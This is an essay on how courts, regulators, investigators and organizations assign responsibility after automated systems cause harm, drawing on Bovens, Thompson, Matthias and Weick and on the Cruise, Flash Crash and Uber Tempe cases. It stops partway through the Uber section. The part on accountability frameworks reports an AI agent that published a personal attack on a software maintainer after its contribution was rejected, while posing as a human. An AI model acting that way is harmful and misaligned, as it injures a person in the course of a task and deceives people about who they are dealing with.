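# How Institutions Assign Responsibility After Automated Systems Act

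## What does it mean to be responsible for what a machine did?

An automated system is software or a machine that selects or carries out actions without a person approving each one. When such a system causes harm, several institutions examine the event. The organization that ran the system holds an internal review, in which people try to form a plausible story from confusing events (researchers call this sensemaking). Accident investigators look for causes, courts decide who pays, and regulators ask whether anyone broke a rule. Each produces an account of what happened and a view about who must answer for it, and these accounts can differ considerably. The worry that nobody will answer for the harm is older than the current generation of AI. In 1996, the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum warned that accountability was eroding in societies that handed more and more of their decisions to computers.

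The question is hard partly because "responsible" has several meanings, which an invented case can help separate. A hospital buys a system that fills its clinics by moving and cancelling appointments on its own. The vendor trained it on past bookings, in which patients who booked at short notice often failed to turn up. One Friday night it cancels thirty-one of Saturday's short-notice bookings to make room for routine check-ups. Most were urgent referrals, and one patient, whose blocked artery a doctor would have found on Saturday, has a stroke on Sunday. The vendor's engineers had not given urgent referrals their own category. The hospital's operations director had switched off the step in which a clerk approved each cancellation, because it slowed things down. The clerk on duty that Saturday saw the list of cancellations and assumed somebody had checked it.

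The patient would have seen a doctor if the system had not cancelled her appointment, if the engineers had categorized the referrals properly, or if the director had left the approval step alone, so all three are among the *causes*. *Duty* narrows the list. The director had a duty to check that her change was safe before she made it, and she would have failed in that duty even if all thirty-one patients had stayed well. *Blame* also requires that she knew or should have known what might happen and was free to act otherwise. If the vendor had assured her in writing that the system never touched urgent referrals, she has at least a partial excuse. *Legal liability* depends on the country's laws, so a hospital may owe the patient compensation even if nobody who works there deserves blame.

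*Mind the Gaps* (Burton, Habli and colleagues, 2019) separates blame from compensation for this reason. It uses "responsibility gap" for cases where people helped to cause an injury but lacked the robust control that would make them blameworthy, and "liability gap" for cases where the injured person bears the loss. A generous insurance scheme would close the liability gap but not the responsibility gap.

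### Answering to somebody

Accountability requires someone who can question the actor, whereas a person can have a duty or deserve blame without ever being questioned. In *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007), the Dutch public-administration scholar Mark Bovens defined accountability as a relationship between an actor and a forum. The actor must explain and justify its conduct, the forum can ask questions and pass judgment, and the actor may face consequences. The actor can be a person or an organization, and the forum can be a court, a parliament, an auditor, a superior or a journalist.

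The definition is narrow on purpose. Bovens complained that the word "accountability" had come to resemble "a dustbin filled with good intentions", and its meaning still varies widely. *Designing for Accountable Agents* (Cranefield and Oren, 2026) cites a review of 217 articles on non-governmental organizations that found 113 different conceptions of accountability. Under Bovens's definition, a hospital that posts its cancellation figures online is transparent but not yet accountable for them, because no particular body can question it. The definition also requires that the actor could face consequences, since otherwise the actor is merely volunteering information. Bovens prefers "consequences" to "sanctions" because an ombudsman can often secure redress without the power to punish.

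The hospital will face several forums at once, which Bovens calls the problem of many eyes. A court applies legal standards, a health inspector looks at procedures, and a professional tribunal asks whether a doctor met the standards of the profession. They ask for different information and judge by different criteria, so they may reach different verdicts even if no one disputes the facts.

Suppose nobody can say why the system cancelled those thirty-one bookings. The hospital can still report which bookings were cancelled and when, but it cannot justify the cancellations without a reason, so the account fails at the explanation step. The forum then has no explanation to question, and it must either accept ignorance as an excuse or pass judgment without quite knowing what it is judging. But Bovens requires the actor to explain its own conduct, and the hospital's conduct includes the decision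 to remove the approval step. A person made that decision for a reason, and the forum can question her about it however opaque the model is. The hospital can therefore still largely account for deploying the system, even though it cannot account for what the system did.

### Many hands

The director will say, with some justification, that she did not act alone. A committee chose the system, the board set a target for full clinics, and the vendor trained the model. The political theorist Dennis Thompson called this the problem of many hands in *Moral Responsibility of Public Officials* (1980). When many officials contribute to a decision in many ways, it is hard to assign moral responsibility for it to any of them.

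Bovens lists four ways a forum can assign responsibility within an organization. It can treat the organization as a single actor, so it doesn't have to work out who did what. It can hold the chief executive answerable for everyone. It can hold any member answerable for the whole organization, which is quick but mostly unjust, since it treats a part-time clerk the same as the director. Or it can judge each person by their own contribution. Bovens finds this last approach morally far more adequate than the second and third, though it also requires the most evidence.

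Thompson (2017), in *Designing Responsibility*, wants forums to go much further in judging individuals than they usually do, largely by refusing bad excuses such as "if I hadn't done it, someone else would have". If that excuses the director, it also excuses each colleague who would have done it in her place, and then no one is responsible. Ignorance is also a poor excuse if an executive should have known that mistakes of that kind were likely, even if she did not foresee the particular one. Responsibility is easier to assign when the outcome is described narrowly. A forum may have no hope of finding who is responsible for a stroke, but it may quickly find who removed a safeguard without a test.

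Thompson concedes that this approach has limits, because the combined faults of everyone involved can still look small beside the harm. The remaining responsibility is for the design of the organization. People who knew that a structure was dangerous, had the power to change it and did nothing may have to answer for the results. Thompson argues that after a failure, the organization should appoint specific people to oversee its structure, so that next time "we will know whom to blame". These overseers need both independence and inside knowledge, which are hard to combine because the people who know an organization best tend to have friends in it.

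Computing increases the number of people who contribute to an outcome, which makes responsibility harder to assign. *Accountability in an Algorithmic Society* (Cooper, Laufer and colleagues, 2022), which Nissenbaum co-wrote, revisits her 1996 argument that this problem arises at four levels. Companies produce software, and no one person in them makes all the decisions. Separate groups write separate modules, often on top of code from outside. Finished programs depend on other programs. And when software runs a physical machine, it can be hard to tell whether the code or the hardware failed. Machine learning involves still more people. One team frames the task and picks the data, another trains and selects the model, and a third monitors it in use. The system may also rest on a pre-trained model from a large company, which many people helped build. Cooper and colleagues nonetheless regard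 tracing a harm through all these contributions as a technical challenge that people can meet, not a limit on what anyone can know.

Nissenbaum named three other barriers to accountability: treating bugs as inevitable, blaming the computer, and owning software while disclaiming liability for it. The excuse that bugs are inevitable has become more plausible since 1996. If a vendor promises a skin-cancer detector that is right 94% of the time, it can call any wrong diagnosis expected because the promise allows for errors. The scheduling vendor could try the same argument about the thirty-one bookings.

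### The responsibility gap

When many hands contribute to a harm, it is hard to find the people at fault. In *The responsibility gap* (2004), Andreas Matthias made the stronger claim that when the machine involved can learn, no one may be at fault.

1. It is just to hold people responsible for an outcome only if they had control over it, which means that they knew the relevant facts and could choose freely among alternatives.
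2. With an ordinary machine, somebody usually has that control. The manual specifies what the machine will do, so the operator answers when it behaves as specified and the manufacturer answers when it does not.
3. A learning machine changes its behavior in use. It has to make mistakes in order to learn, and its maker can neither read off what a neural network has stored nor predict what it will do in a given situation.
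4. In a growing number of settings no human can supervise the machine either, because it is too fast or has information that the human lacks.
5. So there are actions over which neither the maker nor the operator has enough control, and it would be unjust to hold either of them responsible.
6. Society will not give such machines up, because simpler ones cannot do the work.

In one of Matthias's examples, a learning elevator leaves an executive waiting for half an hour on the 34th floor, and he misses a business meeting at considerable cost. The manufacturer may be able to prove that the elevator's performance converges on an optimum, but could not have predicted or prevented this wait. In a footnote, Matthias allows that the manufacturer might still be responsible for *selling* such elevators if the manual did not properly warn of the dangers. In another footnote, about a system that diagnoses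 lung cancer, he says that society as a whole has chosen a risky technology because it expects the benefits to outweigh the risks.

These concessions shift the question from the machine's action to the decision to put the machine to work, which people clearly do control. The conclusion follows if "control" in the first premise means control over what happened in this particular half hour. But if it is enough to control whether to run a known risk, then in most cases the conclusion doesn't follow.

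### One gap or several

*Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence* (Santoni de Sio and Mecacci, 2021) calls Matthias a fatalist and argues that he described only one of four gaps. It adapts to AI the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart's 1968 distinction between role, causal, capacity and liability responsibility. Matthias described the *culpability gap*, in which harm occurs and everyone has a legitimate excuse. A *moral accountability gap* arises when people can no longer explain their own conduct to one another, as when a doctor cannot tell a patient why the software reached its diagnosis. A *public accountability gap* arises when citizens cannot get an explanation from a government agency, perhaps because a private contractor wrote the software and will not disclose how it works. An *active responsibility gap* exists before anything has gone wrong, when engineers or managers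 do not see their duty to prevent harm, or lack the skill or motivation to carry it out.

Distinguishing these gaps is useful because they have different remedies. Compensating a patient doesn't tell her why her appointment disappeared, and making a model perfectly explainable won't make a careless director careful. None of these gaps requires a machine that learns, and a large bureaucracy can produce most of them without automation.

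Other philosophers deny that there is much of a problem. Simpson and Müller, whose 2016 paper Santoni de Sio and Mecacci discuss, point out that bridges sometimes collapse even though everybody took reasonable precautions. They argue that people accept this as long as the overall risk is as low as technology allows and each person's own risk is also kept down. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci agree that some culpability gaps are tolerable, but object that nobody has yet settled what reasonable care means for a system whose behavior emerges in use. If engineers set the standard, they may honestly conclude that no one was at fault, and the public may just as honestly disagree. Courts have met this difficulty in medical negligence cases, and have moved away from relying only on what doctors think is reasonable.

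A blunter reply is that designers, deployers and managers always remain answerable, whatever the machine did. Part of the case for this comes from Cooper and colleagues, who use Nissenbaum's comparison between blaming a computer and blaming the bullet in a shooting, which played a causal part but intended nothing. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci argue that a car company manager who puts a vehicle on the road, knowing that nobody can adequately predict or explain its behavior, is culpable for that decision. They are less sure about developers, who have less say in the decision.

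The blunt reply seems right about accountability, because a forum can always ask an organization why it deployed a system and what it did to keep it safe. But "always" is too strong when the claim is about blame. A hospital might test its scheduler thoroughly, keep the approval step and watch the results, and still have a failure that no one could reasonably have foreseen. If a forum insists on blaming someone even then, it will tend to pick whoever was closest to the failure. That person may be what Madeleine Elish calls a moral crumple zone, someone who takes the blame for a system they had little control over. So Matthias's responsibility gap exists, but it is much smaller than he supposed, and it shrinks every time somebody documents a risk and a manager signs off on it.

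### When no one can answer

In *No One to Blame*, Nguyen, Späthe and colleagues (2026) revive the stronger thesis in a new form, arguing that some configurations of actors, systems and institutions make accountability unachievable "regardless of effort". Drawing on the philosopher John Searle, they treat being accountable as a status, like being a company director, that institutions confer on those they expect to be able to justify conduct, submit to judgment and face consequences. Where no such actor is available, no accountability relationship between actor and forum can exist.

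The framework was built from 15 papers and then refined through 27 interviews with AI professionals. It has nine categories and 20 themes, each turned into a diagnostic question. Some themes are familiar, such as the spread of responsibility within one organization or across a supply chain. Others are new to this literature, such as "nominal responsibility", where the person formally in charge lacks the authority to intervene.

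Nguyen and colleagues tried the questions on OpenClaw, an open-source AI agent (an AI model that uses tools such as a browser or an account to pursue a task over many steps). In February 2026, an OpenClaw agent published a personal attack on a maintainer of the Python library matplotlib after the agent's code contribution was turned down. The agent used an identity that seemed human, and for more than a week nobody could identify the person who ran it. The researchers detected 17 of their 20 conditions.

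That score should be discounted, because by the paper's own reasoning any AI system would fail three of the questions: whether it has legal personhood, whether it has the characteristics of a natural person, and whether it can understand or learn from consequences. The count may also be higher because the paper, by its own account, chose the most autonomous publicly documented agent. And "regardless of effort" means regardless of effort within an unchanged configuration. The paper places its conditions on a continuum. At the far end, accountability is impossible in principle because software cannot experience punishment or remorse, and there the paper recommends assigning liability to humans or restricting deployment. Most conditions fall short of that end, and new rules or redesigned incentives could in principle remove them. The anonymity of the OpenClaw operator looks like one of these,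 since a duty to register agents would help to end it.

Of the 27 people interviewed, 13 had a technical background, seven had a legal one and seven study AI in its social setting. The researchers found them through LinkedIn and personal contacts and spoke to them for 48 minutes on average, as part of a broader project whose questions did not target unaccountability. One researcher coded all the transcripts, and the others reviewed the codes in meetings. Interviews like these are good at revealing what scholars have missed. Twenty coded passages describe practitioners who have no awareness of, or contact with, standards that formally apply to them, a condition that appears in none of the 15 papers. Conversely, the idea that companies protect themselves by presenting AI as too complex to govern appears in 27 passages from the literature and only four from the interviews.

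Such counts show where an idea came from but not how common a condition is in hospitals or banks, as the researchers acknowledge. Interviews are even less able to establish that accountability is impossible, because that is a conceptual claim that depends on the argument about status. One engineering manager told the researchers that "we cannot put an algorithm to jail". The remark is decent evidence of how engineering managers think about sanctions, but not of whether a court could hold the manager's employer liable.

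## How do organizations build an explanation of an event?

Before the hospital can account to a court or an inspector for its thirty-one cancelled appointments, its staff have to agree among themselves on what happened. The best-known theory of how they do this comes from the American organizational psychologist Karl Weick, who began to set it out in *The Social Psychology of Organizing* (1969). Tsoukas, Patriotta and colleagues count the book among the most influential in organization studies, partly because it shifted scholars' attention from organizations as fixed things to organizing as something people have to keep doing. In *Sensemaking, Organizing, and Surpassing* (2020), Weick reduces the theory to a loop from flux to hunches, then to words, then to actions, and back to flux.

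At the hospital, the flux is everything happening on Saturday morning. Phones ring, the waiting room is oddly quiet, a list of cancellations lies on a desk, and many other things happen that have nothing to do with the scheduler. The first step is *noticing*. Nobody can attend to everything, so a receptionist picks out the angry callers and ignores the list. The second step is *labeling*, which determines whom she calls. She rings the IT desk if she thinks the problem is a booking glitch, or a doctor if she thinks it is a patient-safety incident. Her colleagues then *choose a story* that fits what they have noticed and what they already believe, perhaps that Friday's software update failed, because last month's did. Finally, they *act* on that story. The IT desk restores the old bookings from a backup, which overwrites some of what the system did on Friday night, so staff are now trying to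 explain a situation that their own repair has changed.

The story about the update is wrong, but it may persist for quite a while. TheorizeIt's *Theory of Organizational Sensemaking* lists Weick's seven properties of sensemaking, one of which is that plausibility drives it more than accuracy does. Weick wrote in 1995 that "even if accuracy were important, executives seldom produce it" (quoted in the blog post *Plausibility over Accuracy*, 2013). People usually have to act before the facts arrive, so they need what Psych Safety's *Organizing and the Process of Sensemaking* calls "a story good enough to keep acting on", and one that colleagues will accept and repeat. The story still has to account for what people saw, but several stories can usually do that, and people tend to pick the one that is familiar or suits their purposes.

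Weick's remedy is to act on an explanation while still doubting it. Wildland firefighters post lookouts and stay in contact because they trust their understanding of the fire. They also mark at least two escape routes in case that understanding is wrong.

An account also has to suit the people who give it. Weick wrote in 1969 that people make their past deeds look sensible both to themselves and to anyone they feel accountable to. The operations director who switched off the approval step thinks of herself as a careful manager. Suppose she had also assured the board that the change was safe. Both facts make it easier for her to see the vendor's mistake than her own, even if she is perfectly honest. The need to justify herself to a forum therefore starts to shape her account well before any forum asks for it.

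Most of the evidence for this theory comes from case studies, and scholars tend to pick cases in which sensemaking went badly wrong. Almost any account also looks plausible to somebody after the fact. The theory is more useful for its testable prediction that people will stick to an early story when the facts turn against it, especially if they have already told it in public. A robotaxi crash in 2023 left unusually good records for testing this prediction.

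### Cruise and the missing twenty feet

On October 2, 2023, a driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian, knocking her into the path of a driverless taxi, and fled. The taxi, which belonged to Cruise, a company majority-owned by General Motors, hit her and stopped. Its software had mistaken the collision for a side impact, so the taxi then tried to pull over, dragging her about 20 feet. California's Department of Motor Vehicles suspended Cruise's permit on October 24, accusing the company of failing to disclose the dragging. The next day Cruise hired the law firm Quinn Emanuel to find out what its staff had told officials. The firm collected more than 205,000 documents and interviewed 88 people for the report that Cruise (2024) filed with another California regulator.

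Within minutes of the crash, Cruise staff had a 14-second clip that showed the Nissan hitting the woman but ended before the robotaxi dragged her. Early news stories blamed the robotaxi, and the fire department's statement did not mention the Nissan. More than 200 employees passed through an online "war room" that night and the next day, and they mostly noticed that the coverage was unfair to them. One vice president wrote that the company was "under siege". At 12:53 a.m. Cruise posted a press statement about the Nissan. Communications staff also drafted a line telling reporters that the robotaxi had come to a complete stop immediately after the impact. This was false, but as far as Quinn Emanuel could establish, the drafters did not know that yet.

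New evidence then contradicted the story. At 3:45 a.m. an engineer posted that the car had apparently moved with the pedestrian underneath it. More than 100 people attended a 6:00 a.m. meeting where this was discussed, and a 45-second video showing the dragging reached the war room at 6:28. The senior leaders met at 6:45 and considered correcting the press statement, but decided not to. One interviewee recalled the reasoning as "we would lose credibility by editing a previously agreed upon statement". Communications staff kept telling reporters well into the afternoon that the car had come to a complete stop, and they did not delete that claim from their script until October 13.

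Weick's theory predicts this kind of commitment, but it fits the first six hours after the crash much better than it fits the morning. An employee described the leaders that morning as "leaning towards not sharing unless we're backed into a corner", which means they understood the event well enough and were deciding whom to tell.

For officials, the staff planned instead to play the full video and let it "speak for itself". In notes from a preparatory meeting, Cruise's deputy general counsel calls the dragging the "biggest issue". But when the team met the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal car-safety regulator, the engineer played the video over a poor home internet connection. It kept freezing, and nobody mentioned the dragging. Cruise sent NHTSA the video that afternoon but did not give the DMV a copy for another ten days. The video finally played properly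 at a 3:30 p.m. meeting with the city's transit, police and fire departments, where an official asked whether the car was moving with the woman underneath. Two of the four Cruise employees in that meeting had not seen the footage before.

The first two written reports omitted the dragging for more mundane reasons. NHTSA requires a description of what happened before, during and after a crash. Cruise left the drafting to a paralegal, who said he had not heard about the dragging. He sent his draft for approval to three people, including the deputy general counsel who had discussed the "biggest issue" that morning, and nobody brought up adding the dragging. For the ten-day update, he asked colleagues whether there was any news about the incident or the pedestrian. One replied that there wasn't, meaning only that he had no news of her condition, and the paralegal filed a report stating that there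 were no updates. The thirty-day report described the dragging, after GM urged a closer review.

Quinn Emanuel blamed poor leadership, mistakes in judgment, a lack of coordination and an "us versus them" attitude toward regulators. It concluded that the evidence so far did not establish that anyone had set out to mislead regulators. It reasoned that staff who wanted to hide the dragging would hardly have sent NHTSA the full video the same day. That is a fair point, but the firm's evidence had gaps. It interviewed no regulators, some former employees would not talk to it, and forensic reviewers could not determine which video the DMV had seen.

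The firm was also working for Cruise and GM. In *On Cruise's Crash (and Quinn's Report)* (2024), Bryant Walker Smith, who writes on automated driving at Stanford's Center for Internet and Society, notes that the report quotes Cruise's internal discussions at length but contains nothing about GM's. Smith thinks it is clear that Cruise misled the public and that at some point this became intentional. He also thinks the details in the report support this conclusion better than the report's summary does. Even Cruise's blog post releasing the report opened with the hit-and-run driver, though it went on to describe the dragging.

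The authorities reached a harsher result. In September 2024, NHTSA announced that Cruise would pay $1.5 million for failing to report the crash fully (Chapman, 2024, *GM's Cruise hit with fine and consent order for crash*). That November, Cruise accepted responsibility for a criminal charge of giving NHTSA a false record with intent to impede, obstruct or influence its investigation. The company agreed to a $500,000 fine and three years of obligations, and prosecutors deferred the case (U.S. Attorney's Office, Northern District of California, *Cruise Admits To Submitting A False Report To Influence A Federal Investigation*).

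The law firm's finding on intent and the charge address slightly different questions, so they conflict less than they appear to. The law firm considered whether employees had meant to deceive, and relied heavily on the meetings and the video. The charge concerned the written report, and Cruise admitted it as a company in an agreement that avoided a trial. Neither account identifies a person who decided to leave the dragging out of that report. Prosecutors also gave Cruise credit for investigating itself thoroughly and publishing the findings, so the internal account helped the company as well as explaining its conduct.

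### Judging with the ending in hand

Quinn Emanuel wrote that the employees who briefed officials "knew or should have known" about the dragging. Reviewers make judgments like this after learning the outcome, and psychologists have measured how much that knowledge distorts such judgments.

In *Hindsight ≠ Foresight* (1975), Baruch Fischhoff had students read a short account of an 1814 war between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal and estimate the probability of four possible outcomes. He did not tell one group how the war ended, and he told each of four other groups that a different outcome had occurred, which was untrue for most of them. Students who were told no outcome gave a British victory an average probability of 34%, while those told that the British had won gave it 57%. The outcome students were told also changed which facts in the account they thought had mattered. In a second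 experiment, Fischhoff asked students to answer as they would have if they had not known the outcome, and they still inflated its probability. Chen and colleagues repeated the second experiment in 2021 with nearly 900 people and found the same bias.

Unlike hindsight bias, which is a mistake about how foreseeable an event was, outcome bias is a mistake about how good a decision was. Jonathan Baron and John Hershey demonstrated it in *Outcome Bias in Decision Evaluation* (1988), a set of five studies with undergraduates. In one scenario, a physician goes ahead with a heart operation that kills 8% of patients. The students knew everything relevant that the physician knew, so whether the patient lived was no evidence of the decision's quality. They still rated the thinking behind such decisions as better when the outcome was good. Those the researchers asked said outcomes should not count. The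 first study had only 20 participants, but Aiyer and colleagues repeated it in 2023 with 692 and found a larger effect.

The participants in these experiments read short scenarios with nothing at stake, and an investigator with three months and a complete set of messages may do better. The experiments still help identify which criticisms of Cruise depend on hindsight. At 12:40 p.m. on October 3, engineers asked whether to ground the fleet until they had a fix. The chief executive and the chief operating officer decided that the data did not justify it, and the chief executive reportedly called the crash an "edge case". A month later Cruise recalled all 950 of its automated driving systems, and anyone who knows that will think worse of the decision. A fair judgment has to rest on what the two executives knew at 12:40. Criticism of the silence about the dragging does not depend on hindsight,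 because many of the people involved knew about the dragging at the time.

The best protection is to reconstruct the situation as it looked to the people in it. Scott Snook did this for the April 1994 incident in which two American F-15 pilots shot down two friendly helicopters over Iraq, killing 26 people. Weick admires Snook for asking what the pilots thought they were seeing instead of why they decided to fire. Snook concluded, uncomfortably, that he might have made the same mistake. His account makes the pilots' actions easier to understand, but it doesn't settle who should answer for the deaths. Accident investigators have formal methods for this kind of reconstruction, many of which are designed to leave blame to others.

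### Reports that reassure

Quinn Emanuel recommended steps to "restore trust and credibility". The phrase irritated Smith because it implies that Cruise had earned trust to begin with. Scholars of public inquiries find a similar aim in official reports, whose authors have no client to protect.

Robert Gephart's *The Textual Approach* (1993) examines a public inquiry into a fatal pipeline accident in western Canada. Gephart assembled documents and testimony, used a computer to find passages containing words such as "risk" and "blame", and read them closely. In his reading, witnesses and officials worked out blame in the hearing room, through how they described the rules and who had followed them.

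Andrew Brown has applied a similar close reading to finished reports. *Making Sense of Inquiry Sensemaking* (2000) is about the inquiry into Beverley Allitt, a nurse who murdered four children at an English hospital in 1991. Brown identifies passages that make the conduct of the hospital's other staff look normal, and passages that absolve them. In 2004 Brown examined the official report on Piper Alpha, a North Sea oil platform where 167 men died in 1988, and argued that such reports take the politics out of a disaster, strengthen the legitimacy of institutions, and calm people by suggesting that experts can control such dangers. In *Taking off the Heat* (2009), Thierry Boudes and Hervé Laroche read the French reports on the 2003 heat wave, which killed about 15,000 people in France, as stories with characters and plots. They found that the way a report told the story could ease the pressure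 on the authorities.

These studies are good evidence of how report writers try to persuade, but they don't show whether the writers succeeded, because none measured public confidence before and after a report came out. A scholar who expects to find reassurance will also find it in almost any document that ends with recommendations. And a report may reassure people because it is right. The Piper Alpha inquiry made 106 recommendations, which led to a new safety regime for the British offshore industry. Close reading cannot show whether a report deserves the public's confidence, so somebody also has to check the report against the event.

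### The seller and the spoofer

That check can take years. On the afternoon of May 6, 2010, American share prices plunged and then largely recovered within minutes, an event now known as the Flash Crash. More than 20,000 trades were made at prices over 60% away from those of moments earlier, and some shares sold for a penny or for $100,000, according to passages of the official report reprinted by TraderPlanet. Staff of the two federal market regulators, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), published preliminary findings twelve days later and final ones on September 30, according to the CFTC's *Staff Report on May 6, 2010 Market Events* (2010).

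The final report centered on one order. At 2:32 p.m., when investors were already nervous about European debt, a mutual fund company began selling 75,000 E-Mini contracts worth about $4.1 billion. These contracts are bets on the future level of the S&P 500 share index. The company used an algorithm that aimed to sell at 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, whatever the price. High-frequency traders and others bought the contracts at first. As volume rose, the algorithm sold faster, and eventually there were too few buyers, first for the E-Mini and then for individual shares.

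This explanation is reasonably complicated, and the press simplified it. The Trade's *Mutual fund algo was 'flash crash' smoking gun* and CNNMoney's *Trading program sparked May 'flash crash'* (2010) each named a single culprit in the headline. (The same thing happened to the Cruise report. The blogger Dan Luu read five news stories about it and suspected that four were written by people who had not read the report itself.) The officials had not named the seller in the flash crash, but the press widely identified it as the asset manager Waddell & Reed. The firm replied that it was one of perhaps 250 investors trading the contract that day and had not meant to disrupt anything (CNNMoney 2010). The flash crash report contained no recommendations for preventing another crash.

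In April 2015, British police arrested the trader Navinder Singh Sarao. The CFTC (2015) accused him of spoofing, which here meant placing sell orders he intended to cancel, to give other traders a false impression of selling pressure. He had allegedly modified off-the-shelf software to keep four to six very large sell orders at least three or four price levels from the best offer, and to move them whenever the market moved. On the day of the crash, the program ran for more than two hours before the plunge and put close to $200 million of downward pressure on the price. The agency alleged that this "contributed to" the conditions that led to the crash. Sarao pleaded guilty to spoofing and wire fraud in 2016, and in 2020 a judge sentenced him to a year of home detention.

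The two accounts are compatible. A huge sale can crash a market that a spoofer has already unbalanced, and $4.1 billion of real selling is about twenty times the size of Sarao's display. Sarao's plea did not establish how much of the crash he caused. Even so, the accounts feature completely different actors, partly because the documents had different purposes. The 2010 report could explain how the market broke by describing a mechanism, but a complaint about manipulation has to identify a manipulator. Investigators may also have failed to notice Sarao's orders, in Weick's sense of noticing, because nearly all of them were cancelled and would not have turned up in a search that started from completed trades.

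Someone outside the agencies seems to have drawn their attention to Sarao. Hagens Berman, a law firm, attributes the cases to a whistleblower it represented, though it had an obvious interest in advertising that. Themis Trading's *The UK Flash Crash Spoofer Case Brings More Questions Than Answers* (2015) also holds the regulators responsible. It argues that they should explain why nobody had stopped the manipulation, which by the CFTC's own account had gone on for over five years. A regulator that writes the official explanation is unlikely to give its own role much prominence.

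### Sharing the story

If every account of an event leaves out somebody's part, perhaps the people involved should construct one together. De Vaujany, Leclercq-Vandelannoitte and colleagues propose roughly this in *Rethinking responsibility in the digital age* (*MIS Quarterly*, 2025). They argue that the traditional idea of responsibility assumes that causes run in a straight line, that an act and its consequences occur close together, and that morality concerns intentions. Their counterexample is a harmless post on X that an algorithm spreads to strangers in a new context, perhaps years later, making its author look like a bigot.

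De Vaujany and colleagues replace the traditional idea with the French philosopher Paul Ricoeur's notion of *imputation*, which means attributing an action to its true author. Other people can impute an action to someone ("you are the one who did that"). Responsibility can also come with a role, such as parent or manager. Or people can impute an action to themselves, including one they haven't yet performed ("I am the one who will deal with that"). In their account, all of this happens through stories that connect events into a plot. Digital systems contribute to these stories because, unlike a murderer's knife, they record and link who did what and when. The plot also has to include things that people failed to do.

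For a case like Cruise's, the most useful part of the theory is its attention to omissions. The company mostly had to answer for what it repeatedly did not say. A chronology of actions would leave out the afternoon of October 3, when any of several people could have called the regulators back but none did.

MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *Rethink Responsibility in the Age of AI* presents a version of the proposal for managers, which it calls "narrative responsibility". It recommends looking beyond the technical fault to the pressures and assumptions behind it, distributing "ownership, not blame", and making this kind of reflection routine. Its main example is the self-driving Uber car that killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona, in 2018. Prosecutors charged the safety driver, while the courts and the public gave much less attention to the company's design decisions and safety culture.

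A story that includes everybody's contribution may let everybody off. In this friendlier version of Thompson's problem of many hands, colleagues reflect together on how the system failed, and nobody in particular has to answer for it. De Vaujany and colleagues make much the same complaint about rival theories, warning of "possible irresponsibility" in one group and a "dilution of responsibility" in another. They defend their own theory by arguing that imputation attaches actions to particular people. But they give no clear rule for choosing between stories that attach the same action to different people, which is usually what the parties dispute. The managers' version concedes that companies could use the method to "diffuse or obscure accountability", especially when leaders control the story, and that the method cannot replace legal duties.

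The Cruise case shows how easily that can happen. By the morning of October 3, a great many people at the company had built a shared story, and it was about the Nissan. It is not clear that involving more people inside the company would have improved it. Outsiders did more to challenge it. City officials asked whether the car was moving with the woman underneath, a local politician told a *Forbes* reporter about the dragging, and another agency told the DMV. These outsiders acted as a forum in Bovens's sense, or at least the beginnings of one, because they could ask questions the company had not chosen.

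The worry is justified when only the people an explanation might excuse have written it, but it is much weaker when outsiders can question the explanation and someone is identified as responsible for each omission. Quinn Emanuel came close to that standard in one passage. Engineers had presented their analysis of the dragging at two meetings around midday on October 3, and the firm wrote that the government affairs employees who attended should have gone back to NHTSA and the DMV that same day.

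## How do accident investigators find causes without assigning blame?

The formal methods for reconstructing accidents come largely from aviation, where governments agreed decades ago to keep the search for causes separate from the assignment of blame. The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), a United Nations agency, maintains the rules in Annex 13 to the Chicago Convention, the treaty behind international civil aviation. SKYbrary's *ICAO Laws and Regulations* (2022) reproduces the provision that makes prevention the "sole objective" of an investigation and excludes apportioning blame or liability. Prosecutors can still charge a pilot, and families can still sue an airline, but ICAO's *Manual of Aircraft Accident and Incident Investigation* (2015) requires countries to keep such proceedings separate from the investigation.

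A pilot who expects investigators to pass her words to a prosecutor will probably say as little as possible, and another crew may then die because of the same mistake. Annex 13 therefore restricts the release of witness statements and cockpit recordings for other purposes, although a country's judicial authorities can override the restriction. The annex also lets countries with different interests take part in the investigation. Uniting Aviation's *What are the accident investigation provisions in Annex 13* explains that a country that lost many citizens may send an expert, who can visit the scene and will receive the final report.

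In the United States, the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) applies the same principle to roads, railways, ships and pipelines as well as aircraft. It is an independent federal agency that cannot fine anyone, bring charges or write safety rules. Its regulations describe its investigations as having "no formal issues and no adverse parties". Federal law bars litigants from using any part of a board report in a civil suit for damages over the accident. The bar does not cover the underlying evidence, so a plaintiff can still obtain the video the board used and hire an expert to interpret it.

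The board relies on a *party system*, in which it invites the organizations that made or ran the equipment to help establish the facts. It excludes their lawyers and insurers, and it writes the conclusions itself. In the investigation of the 2018 Uber crash in Tempe, the parties were two Volvo companies, Uber's Advanced Technologies Group and the Arizona Department of Transportation. They knew the most about the car and the testing program, but also had a great deal to lose. The board checked the speed and movement data Uber supplied against Volvo's recorders and found that they matched, but no other recorder in the car held the data Uber supplied on how its software had classified the pedestrian.

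An investigation ends with a statement of *probable cause*, the board's formal view of what caused the accident. The board may add *contributing factors*, conditions that made the accident more likely or worse. It then issues recommendations, which recipients can reject.

### The last six seconds in Tempe

At 9:58 p.m. on March 18, 2018, Elaine Herzberg was pushing a bicycle across Mill Avenue, outside any crosswalk. A Volvo fitted with Uber's experimental driving system approached at about 45 miles per hour. In the driver's seat was the operator, Rafaela Vasquez, whose job was to watch the road and take over in an emergency. The NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) uses the car's log to reconstruct what happened next.

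| Seconds before impact | Software's classification of the pedestrian | Predicted path and response |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | Not in the car's path |
| 5.2 | Unknown object | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Traveling along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternates between vehicle and unknown object | Alternates between stationary and traveling along the next lane |
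| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Traveling along the next lane |
| 1.5 | Unknown object | Stationary, partly in the car's lane; the car plans to steer around it |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's path; the software holds back braking for one second |
| 0.2 | Bicycle | Still in the car's path; an alarm sounds and the car plans to slow gradually |
| 0.02 | | Vasquez takes the steering wheel |

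The sensors detected Herzberg in plenty of time, but the software never classified her as a pedestrian. Every time the classification changed, the software discarded her earlier positions and treated her as a new object, so it could not detect that she was walking steadily across the road. It also did not account for people crossing outside a crosswalk.

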